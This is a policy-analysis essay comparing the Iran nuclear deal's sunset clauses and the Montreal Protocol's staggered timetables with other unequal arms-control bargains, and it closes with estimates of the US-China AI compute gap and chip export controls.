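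Critics in the United States and Israel focused on what Iran could do when the limits ended. In March 2015 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that the emerging deal "paves Iran's path to the bomb". He wanted restrictions to last until Iran changed its behavior toward its neighbors, but the deal set end dates instead. An early clean report from the IAEA could speed up sanctions relief, but continuing doubts could not extend the nuclear limits unless another party reopened or ended the deal. Iran could keep every promise for fifteen years and then legally build a large enrichment industry that would put it weeks from a bomb.

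President Barack Obama conceded in an interview that April that Iran might need much less time to produce bomb material by years 13 and 14 of the deal. His government answered that the deal should be compared with no deal, since Iran was then only months away from producing that material and was under no agreed permanent limit. The ban on weapons work and the wider inspections were also meant to continue after the other limits expired. The critics correctly calculated what Iran would be able to do after 2031, but their calculations could not show whether it would choose to do it. The deal did not last long enough to show which side had judged Iran correctly.

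### What the sunsets caused

None of the main nuclear limits had expired when President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump called the end dates "totally unacceptable", but also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. American and European diplomats had been negotiating a supplement to the deal for months, and the end dates were the hardest point to settle. They therefore contributed to the withdrawal but did not make it inevitable, since the other five powers accepted the same dates and stayed in the deal.

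Iran's expansion had a different cause, the return of sanctions. The agreement recorded Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. Iran waited a year for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade and then broke the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits of 300 kg on its stockpile and 3.67 percent on enrichment, more than eleven years before they were due to end. It began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

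Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, two days before the next planned round of US-Iran talks. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

An end date had a more direct effect on the return of UN sanctions. Under a procedure called snapback, a party could complain to the Security Council of serious non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. Britain and France, as permanent members, could each veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from a complaint by either of them.

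The Council's resolution endorsing the deal was due to end on 18 October 2025, and snapback would end with it. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August. They offered a short extension if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they and Iran did not reach agreement. The sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The three European governments were responding to years of Iranian breaches, but the end date meant they had to use snapback by October or lose it.

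### War and a proposed halt to enrichment

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June and gave themselves until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear program and the removal of sanctions. They missed the deadline.

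Reports before the signing described a new time limit. Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) said Iran would halt enrichment for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its nuclear facilities. Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, relaying CBS News, added that Iran would receive financial relief in stages as it complied, but also quoted an Iranian source who denied that Iran had approved any text. American officials who read a draft to journalists said it would waive sanctions without permanently ending them and would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)).

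If such a halt had begun in 2026, it would have ended between 2041 and 2046. Iran would then have had to rebuild its industry almost from nothing, whereas the 2015 deal let it keep enriching and improve its machines while it waited. The proposal therefore partly met the objections to the 2015 deal's end dates. It would also have taken away the working enrichment program that Iran had treated as proof of its right to enrich. A time limit would have let Iran's leaders say that they had not renounced enrichment forever, but they would have had much less to show for the years of the halt.

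By November Iran and the United States were far apart. Iran's foreign ministry said it had held no recent nuclear talks and did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council refused to send the enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Higashi (2026), in *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, writes that the United States wants one comprehensive agreement, while Iran wants to proceed step by step. In December Iran's atomic energy chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorized nuclear talks.

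A staged agreement would give Iran some sanctions relief before it gave up its uranium, which matters to Iran because it lost most of the previous deal's benefits in that deal's third year. The United States worries that a first stage might ease the pressure on Iran while leaving the uranium in place.

### The ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol

In the mid-1980s, industrial countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries had done little of the damage but were beginning to buy refrigerators. If they had faced the same deadline as industrial countries, they would have had to give up a cheap technology just as they could afford it.

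Under the rule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled substances per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". Like the NPT's cut-off date, the threshold selects countries without naming them, but it gives the selected countries lighter duties. A country using the delay also had to ensure that its use did not exceed 0.3 kg per person.

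For China, which then had about 1.1 billion people, that ceiling allowed about 330,000 tons a year, roughly a third of world use. The other parties badly needed China to join, but China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries would pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The delay had already been on offer in 1987, so it was probably the money that persuaded them to join.

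Article 5 also says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on effective financial help and the transfer of technology. A country that has taken every practicable step but cannot comply because the help is inadequate may notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Until they meet, they cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it. Unlike the disarmament pledge in the NPT, this gave the weaker parties a remedy if the stronger ones did not keep their commitments.

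Both groups eventually had to meet the same limits. Developed countries gave up CFCs in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. The gap grew to fourteen years because developed countries moved their deadline up from 2000 to 1996, while developing countries' ten extra years still ran from 2000. For the pesticide methyl bromide, the deadlines were 2005 and 2015. For HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs, they are 2020 and 2030, with small allowances for servicing old equipment.

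### The Kigali timetables

Many companies replaced these gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that the agreement will avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

| Group | HFC baseline years | First limit | First cut | Final cut |
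|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 2019 | 10% in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Iran | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

Five developed countries in eastern Europe and central Asia, including Russia, have slightly different early steps but the same final cut in 2036. The ten hot countries received more time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in high temperatures.

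Under the Kigali rules, countries make similar percentage cuts but end with different limits, because each measures its cut from its own baseline. A country that used more in its baseline years is allowed to use more permanently. Suppose a country that normally uses 100 units a year raises its use to 130 during those years. Leaving aside an extra allowance based on its past use of HCFCs, an 80 percent cut would leave it with 26 units instead of 20. The CFC rules limited this tactic by setting a developing country's baseline at the lower of its average use for 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kg per person. The Kigali rules have no per-person cap.

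### How well the parties have complied

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). A July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary note says that all but one of the developed parties had met their first HFC targets and that almost all developing countries in the earlier group had met the 2024 freeze.

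The draft may be too generous in calling it a significant achievement that developing countries' use of HFCs peaked in 2022, before any limit applied to them. For most of them, 2022 was the last baseline year, so companies had a reason to buy more before it ended and less afterward. The allowance for past HCFC use also made the first freeze easier to meet. The cuts that begin in 2029 will be a better test.

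There has also been cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although every country was supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, an especially powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports implied. Air measurements can show that global emissions are higher than governments report, but they do not always show who is responsible.

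Money may become a larger problem. The fund's previous three-year budget, just under $1 billion, was its largest ever, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica). The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The secretariat considers this adequate, but it is 57 percent of the panel's lower estimate. If the money falls short, developing countries can cite Article 5 just as their first HFC cuts fall due.

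### Who gains from waiting

The two designs reward patience differently. The table follows the 2015 deal as if every party had kept it.

| Years | Iran deal | Who gains as time passes | Kigali Amendment | Who gains as time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2025 | All or most limits apply | Mainly the six powers | Developed countries cut first, and most developing countries freeze in 2024 | Developing countries |
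| 2026–2030 | The cap on old centrifuges ends | Iran | The hot countries freeze and other developing countries start to cut | Developing countries, but less |
| 2031–2046 | The enrichment and stockpile limits end | Iran | Developed countries reach their final cut, and others follow | Developing countries, less at each step |
| From 2047 | Only permanent duties remain | Iran | All have made final cuts of 80 or 85 percent | No group |

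Iran's best course under a sunset was to comply, collect the benefits and wait for the limits to expire. Its reasons to stay would have grown each year, as fewer years of restraint remained before equal treatment. But with three years left, for example, the other powers would have had a strong reason to demand an extension, because their protection would soon end. A sunset can therefore keep the restricted party in the agreement while making the other parties more anxious.

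Delay also benefits developing countries under Kigali, since they can use cheap HFCs for longer and buy alternatives after richer countries have paid to develop them. But they still have to meet the limit eventually, and companies that expect to sell air conditioners after 2045 already know that HFCs have a limited future. Developed countries also have to cut first, so developing countries don't have to rely on a promise like the one in Article VI of the NPT.

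The different results do not prove that converging timetables work better. Replacing a refrigerant costs money, but it doesn't leave a country open to attack, and chemical companies could profit from selling the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade in controlled substances with countries that stayed outside it. Iran and its opponents were bargaining over the ability to build a bomb, and a fund could not easily compensate a country for giving that up.

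Even the ozone timetable has drawn complaints from the stronger parties. China still counts as a developing country under the protocol, although it has become a major industrial power and the largest producer of HFCs. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, it first declared, by 96 votes to 0, that China was not a developing country. It also told the State Department to seek a change in China's classification, but China has kept the later deadline.

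## What made the designs acceptable and what made them fail

The Iran deal and the Montreal Protocol both used dates to soften unequal limits. The United States left the Iran deal in its third year, while the Montreal Protocol has lasted for more than three decades, so the design alone doesn't determine how long an agreement lasts. The table compares sixteen treaties and proposals. The disadvantaged party is the one left weaker by the limit or required to give up more.

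| Treaty or proposal | Disadvantaged party | Design | Received in return | Accepted? | How long it held | Claim the wording later supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Japan | Open ratio with an offset | Freeze on Pacific bases | Yes | Until the end of 1936 | Parity for Japan |
| London, 1930 | Japan | Ratio with a delay | Nearly 70% of American tonnage | Yes | Until the end of 1936 | New terms at the next conference |
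| British proposal, 1934 | Japan | Self-declared limits | No stated rank | No | – | – |
| Paris agreements, 1954 | West Germany | Self-declared limit | Sovereignty and NATO membership | Yes | Many limits lifted by the mid-1980s | None of note |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | China | One rule for all | Less fallout | Not by China | Still in force | A ban on underground tests too |
| NPT, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | Disarmament pledge | Nuclear technology and limits on neighbors | By almost all, but not India | Since 1970 | Disarmament by the five powers |
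| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, in launchers | Temporary unequal freeze | Nothing in the text | Yes | For its five-year term | Equal totals |
| SALT II, 1979 | United States, in heavy missiles | Equal ceiling, freedom to mix | Equal total | Signed, never ratified | Broadly until late 1986 | Equality in forces as well as totals |
| CFE, 1990 | Soviet Union, then Russia | Equal ceilings for two groups | Limits on NATO | Yes | Until Russia's suspension in 2007 | Relief from outdated groups and zones |
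| German troop limit, 1990 | Germany | Self-declared limit | Unification and Soviet withdrawal | Yes | Still in force | Troop limits for others |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | China and India | One rule for all | An end to others' tests | By China, not India | Not in force; moratoria since 1996 | Testing "on an equal basis" |
| Fissile material cut-off | Pakistan | One rule for all | Nothing agreed | No | – | Inclusion of existing stocks |
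| New START, 2010 | United States, in cuts to deployed forces | Equal ceiling, freedom to mix | Inspections and a cap on Russia | Yes | 2011 to 2026 | None of note |
| New START ceilings for China, 2019–20 | China | Equal ceiling | Equal legal rank | No, and never formally offered | – | American cuts to China's level |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Iran | Sunset clauses | Sanctions relief | Yes | 2016 to 2018 | A right to enrich uranium |
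| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Developing countries | Converging timetable | Extra time, then money | Yes, after the fund was agreed | Still in force | Continued funding |

### What separated the lasting bargains

Germany received the most reliable compensation. It regained most of its sovereignty in 1955 and its unity in 1990, and nobody could easily take either back. Iran also received its main benefit early, but one American president could reverse the sanctions relief that another had granted. How easily compensation can be revoked therefore seems to matter more than when it arrives. A promise of compensation can also work if the weaker party can withhold something in return, as developing countries can under the Montreal Protocol.

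Equal ceilings were easiest to defend when each side led on a different, reasonable measure. In 1979 the Soviet Union had more launchers and bombers, but the United States had nearly twice as many warheads. China had no such measure to cite in 2019, and none exists under the NPT, since a state either has the bomb or doesn't. Disputes over numbers can also block a treaty, as the one over the size of the Warsaw Pact's forces did for years.

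A weaker party also has to consider where it will stand later. Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 percent partly because Japan would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. China's position has been improving, so it loses less by waiting. A rising power may still accept a limit, as China did when it signed the 1996 test ban, but China had just finished the tests it wanted.

Temporary limits helped governments sign in 1930, 1972 and 2015, but they did less to keep the agreements in place, because the parties eventually had to agree on what would follow. A permanent limit can last without drawing much attention if it stops constraining anyone, as Germany's troop limit did. The NPT's division of states into two classes is harder to forget, even for states that don't want to build a bomb.

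### Equal treatment and equal numbers

The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee argues that rising powers want recognition as equals of the great powers, as well as security and wealth. In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he explains how an institution's openness and procedural fairness shape how rising powers behave. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. The UN Security Council is closed because it has no room for new permanent members with vetoes, while the International Monetary Fund is more open because it ties votes to economic power. Procedural fairness is how impartially the institution treats a rising power compared with the established ones. The theory makes four predictions.

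| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new leaders | Cooperate | Try to change the rules |
| Closed to new leaders | Try to widen the leadership | Challenge the institution |

In this theory, equality depends more on a state's place in the institution than on its share of the weapons. Mukherjee said in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023) that the great powers treated Japan as an equal at Washington, and that Japan made large concessions to keep this status. In his account, membership of the Big Three mattered more than the 60 percent ratio.

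India's rejection of the NPT and China's acceptance of it both support the theory. Mukherjee (2022), in *India and the International Order of the Cold War*, finds that India supported non-proliferation, despite the threat from China, as long as the talks allowed it symbolic equality and the nuclear club remained open. India turned against the treaty when the superpowers' draft closed the club to new members. China denounced the test ban that three other powers had written in 1963, but later joined the NPT as one of its five privileged members.

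China's refusal to discuss ceilings in 2020 is harder to explain with the theory, because New START's limits would have given China the same legal rank as the United States and Russia. Mukherjee could reply that the procedure was unfair because the other two had written the rules without China. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if the same offer can be classified as equal or unfair once the response is known. West Germany and Japan are also hard to explain, because both joined the NPT although it did not allow them to be nuclear-weapon states. American protection gave them a reason to sign that India lacked.

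Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, questions Mukherjee's claim that the American ban on Japanese immigration in 1924 was a turning point. Japan still negotiated seriously at Geneva in 1927 and signed the London treaty in 1930, and Oh sees little difference in openness or fairness between those conferences and the Washington conference. He argues that civilian and naval leaders agreed to trade military strength for standing and sound finances until the depression of 1930–31 discredited them. Armaments fell from 47.8 percent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930, which is hard to reconcile with an early break. The immigration ban may still have weakened the treaties' supporters, but it didn't yet change government policy.

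Ward, reviewing Mukherjee's book *Ascending Order*, makes a related criticism. The theory treats each state as a single rational actor, but Mukherjee's own history of Japan depends on a struggle between moderates and militarists. Ward also asks why leaving an institution should raise a state's status, when status depends on recognition by others. Oates (2023), also reviewing the book, suggests that rising powers may object to injustice itself as well as to their own exclusion. India's complaints about the NPT are consistent with either motive.

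Even if Mukherjee is right, established powers can offer equality to only so many states, because status is scarce and, as he says, a club becomes less prestigious as it grows.

### End dates and renegotiation

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos hypothesizes that governments will prefer a treaty of limited duration when later events could greatly change who gains from it. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, tests this on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security from 1925 to 2004. About 60 percent involved a high degree of uncertainty about the future, and more than half had a limited duration. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that over 80 percent of the economic agreements in the same sample had an end date, compared with just over half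 of the environmental ones.

Her clearest example also involved openly unequal limits. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted flexibility. They probably could not have agreed on a permanent division, but every country could accept the quotas for a few years. New agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

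An end date can make such a commitment more credible. Suppose a growing state's fair share rises by two percentage points a year, and it will leave once its quota is more than ten points too low. It will abandon a permanent quota after five years. If the parties reset the quotas every four years, the gap never exceeds eight points and the state has no reason to leave. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) develops a similar formal model, in which the parties learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate it.

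The failure of the CFE Treaty supports Koremenos's argument. The treaty had no end date, and its members never managed to replace limits meant for two blocs that no longer existed. The American and Soviet agreements did better for a time. Koremenos measures success by how long cooperation lasts rather than how long any single treaty does, and nuclear limits lasted in some form, with interruptions, from 1972 to 2026.

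Renegotiation can also fail, as it did with Japan in 1936. Brazil gave up 8.4 percentage points over two decades, while Japan wanted to go from 60 percent of the American limit to 100 percent at once. An end date gives the parties an occasion to renegotiate, but they still have to find terms that both prefer to no agreement. Parties can also adjust a treaty that has no end date. Members of the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly changed its deadlines and added new gases.

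*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that an agreement's duration depends on the agreements and institutions already in place as well as on uncertainty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the international agreements he surveyed specified conditions that would end the whole agreement. Negotiators have evidently found it easier to agree on dates and rights of withdrawal than on what would have to change before a limit was no longer needed.

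### Bargains between unequal powers

Much of the writing on asymmetric arms control assumes that the stronger party wants to protect its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* connects this aim to the theory that particular states cause wars, because people who believe this will want limits that favor those states' rivals. War on the Rocks notes that historians increasingly describe American arms control as a competitive strategy that used negotiations to promote the country's advantages.

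A strong state is likely to offer concessions that require little sacrifice. Hughes, for example, froze bases that Congress was unlikely to fund, and Johnson opened civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. Koremenos similarly expects powerful states to demand special procedural rights, such as weighted votes or inspections that apply only to others. The NPT gives the nuclear powers a veto over amendments and exempts them from compulsory inspection. The large Soviet cuts of 1990 don't fit this pattern, although by then the Soviet Union was no longer negotiating from strength.

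Another essay in War on the Rocks urges the United States to explore deals with asymmetric terms and to stop treating missile defense as non-negotiable. Trading across fields should make more bargains possible, and the settlements with Japan in 1922 and Germany in 1954 support this. The 1972 freeze suggests that the text should also name the compensation, so that a government can point to it.

Theorists of negotiation also disagree about whether an even or an uneven balance of power makes success more likely. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations* defends a version of the second view that is meant to cover both kinds of case. The table doesn't favor either view, since near-equals concluded SALT II and New START, and very unequal parties concluded the NPT and the German settlements. The balance of power seems to have affected which design the parties used more than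 whether they could agree.

### The missing failures

Thirteen of the sixteen rows describe agreements that governments concluded. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The winner of a war imposed some of these agreements, so a signature doesn't always mean that the terms were acceptable. The table covers roughly one in twenty of the agreements, chosen because their designs are interesting. It therefore can't show how often any design succeeds, and it probably makes all the designs look better than they are.

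Koremenos's random sample avoids hand-picking cases, but it too contains only agreements that states concluded. Nobody has a list of the bargains that governments privately considered and dropped because one side was sure to refuse.

Comparing responses to the same or similar treaties, and including proposals that failed, is more informative than listing successes. These comparisons mostly suggest that wording had a limited effect. West Germany signed the NPT and India did not. China refused the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty but signed the stricter Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Britain's 1934 offer to Japan, the proposed fissile material cut-off and the long talks on troops in central Europe all used neutral wording, but none produced an agreement.

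### How much material interests explain

Security interests explain most of the refusals. China in 1963, India in 1968 and Pakistan since 2009 each had reason to think that the proposed rule would leave it less secure. Security interests also explain some acceptances that look like concessions. The National Interest points out that the Washington Conference let Japan gain security at sea without paying for a new generation of battleships.

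Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a more general material explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but monitoring can also expose a state's weaknesses to an enemy. When no level of inspection meets both needs, the states keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programs, the Cold War and the rivalries between the world wars. Equal wording does not solve the problem, which also fits Khrushchev's fear of inspectors in 1963 and China's reluctance to disclose a small nuclear force.

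Two cases are hard to explain by material interests alone. At Vladivostok the American government insisted on matching totals, although Kissinger saw little military value in them. In 1934 Japan demanded parity, though its own strategic rule required less, and risked a building race it was likely to lose. That October, according to Oh, Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo said that any agreement to stay below an equal maximum would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". But Japan's navy may simply have wanted more ships. President Roosevelt was skeptical of such appeals to pride, and called Matsudaira's complaints about the immigration law a "smoke screen".

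The rule for acceptance implies this mixed record, because wording decides the outcome only when the weaker party's material gain is modest. Survey experiments on equal shares also suggest that a blunter text does cause a loss of status. When the gain is large, wording may still affect which version the parties sign.

### Resentment and domestic attack

A formula that hides unequal limits may only postpone the dispute over them. German governments cited the Versailles preamble against the Allies, and Iran's delegate cited Article VI against the nuclear powers in 2026. Opponents of SALT II could tell Americans that the treaty only appeared equal.

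Openly unequal limits drew criticism even faster. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment less than four months after Nixon signed the Interim Agreement, and Kato Kanji condemned the naval ratio on the day Japan accepted it. But the ratio's opponents had this grievance for a decade before they could use it to change policy. According to Oh, the Japanese press welcomed the London treaty in 1930, and a crowd cheered the returning delegates at Tokyo Station. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the conference and the invasion of Manchuria and began trying to regain it in mid-1933.

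Equal wording is also unlikely to fool the legislators who know most about the forces. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that dovish presidents lack credibility when they propose reductions, so they make concessions to win the support of informed legislators. It calls these concessions a ratification premium. Kennedy made a similar concession in 1963, when he accepted the Joint Chiefs' demand for continued underground testing. A formula that makes unequal limits look equal may spare a government some public embarrassment and still leave it needing to make such concessions.

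Formulas that promise something beyond the limits themselves are the most likely to cause lasting resentment. Non-nuclear states can quote Article VI for as long as any of the five powers keeps its weapons. But the parties to an equal ceiling have done what it requires once they are below the limit, so a critic can complain about the remaining forces but can't accuse the other side of breaking its word.

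## The compute balance and the limits proposed so far

AI chips are harder to count than battleships were for the naval powers of 1921, because chips sit inside closed buildings, pass through resellers and can serve a customer on another continent. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the American lead in total compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Other estimates from 2026 vary from about 2 to 1 to about 25 to 1, mostly because they measure different things.

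### Counting China's compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a detailed public tally of China's compute, adding up four kinds of supply and converting them to H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
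| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese production are the most reliable, because they come largely from company reports and sales data. For smuggled and rented chips, the author gave each unknown quantity a plausible range, drew values at random 200,000 times and looked at the spread of the results. The medians of those results shift easily with new evidence. When news broke of an alleged plot by Super Micro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

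A companion article started instead with the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts smuggling higher, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its evidence on how the chips were diverted comes mainly from indictments and press reports, so that evidence depends on which smugglers got caught.

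Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's compute by ChinaTalk's figures, and almost half according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* A treaty that limited holdings would require China to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that it obtained in breach of American law, and to reveal who supplied them. The talks on troops in central Europe stalled for years over troop numbers, which were much simpler to count.

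### A different ratio for each measure

| What is measured | United States | China | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, end of 2025 | Over 70% of the world total, in five companies | Just over 5% | 14:1 |
| Where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7:1 |
| Chips in the US against all chips China can use | 14.4 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 5:1 |
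| Computing power of chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | 25:1 |
| Two of the largest sites, November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Horinger | 14:1 |
| Electric capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | 2:1 |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They leave out smuggled and rented chips, which makes China look weaker, but they also leave out every American owner except the five largest. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI's second estimate, which uses customs records to track chips to the country where they end up, halves the ratio.

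Adding rented chips narrows the gap again. The third row is a rough calculation that compares 72 percent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million, with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in the United States, so both sides' figures include them. Negotiators would have to decide how to assign rented chips. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a treaty could assign those chips to China, to Malaysia or to the company that owns them.

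Production gives the widest ratio. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, trails Nvidia in both performance per chip and number of chips made. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two gaps in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and get a total gap of roughly 25 times. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall relative to Nvidia's, from just under 4 percent in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028, if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. But factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's processors, so a limit on production would be very lenient to the United States if it counted only what American factories make, and very strict if it counted everything American companies design.

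Even a plain count of chips can mislead. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules. These amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, because that unit measures peak arithmetic speed. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. A government with many H20s could insist on H100-equivalents to make its holdings look small, while its rival could insist on counting chips or measuring their memory.

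Electric power is the easiest measure of compute to observe from outside, and the one that most overstates China's position. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than a thousand Chinese data centers and reports over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centers that hold no AI chips. Huawei's chips also do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so an equal limit on power would leave China with less compute.

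### Two large sites compared

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a data center's capacity and judge whether it is operating, without access to the building. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centers in China. From the amount of heat the rooftop cooling units could remove, they inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They excluded one zone because its nearly identical buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Blurred fans in one image suggested that the equipment was running.

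For the next step, they relied on less direct evidence, using Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips would have been available four months before each building opened. They estimated that the three buildings already operating hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 0.76 H100-equivalents for each 910C, the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

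Satellites can establish that a large AI site exists and roughly how much power it can use, but Horinger could have four times as much compute at the top of the range as at the bottom, so inspectors would need to see the chips to verify the amount.

### Unequal rules already in force

The United States already limits Chinese compute through export controls, which China never agreed to. When it tightened them in 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips almost freely. Most other countries, including some members of the European Union, faced national caps equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips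 through 2027, though they could qualify for more. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none.

American companies and allied governments protested the tiers, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the new regulations, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The caps ranked states as openly as the naval ratio had, but most of the states they ranked second were friendly to the United States.

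A new formula followed in January 2026, after President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, but it had about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the license terms. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the rule capped exports of each chip to China at half of its American sales. Exporters also had to have the chips tested in the United States and certify that the sales would not delay American orders.

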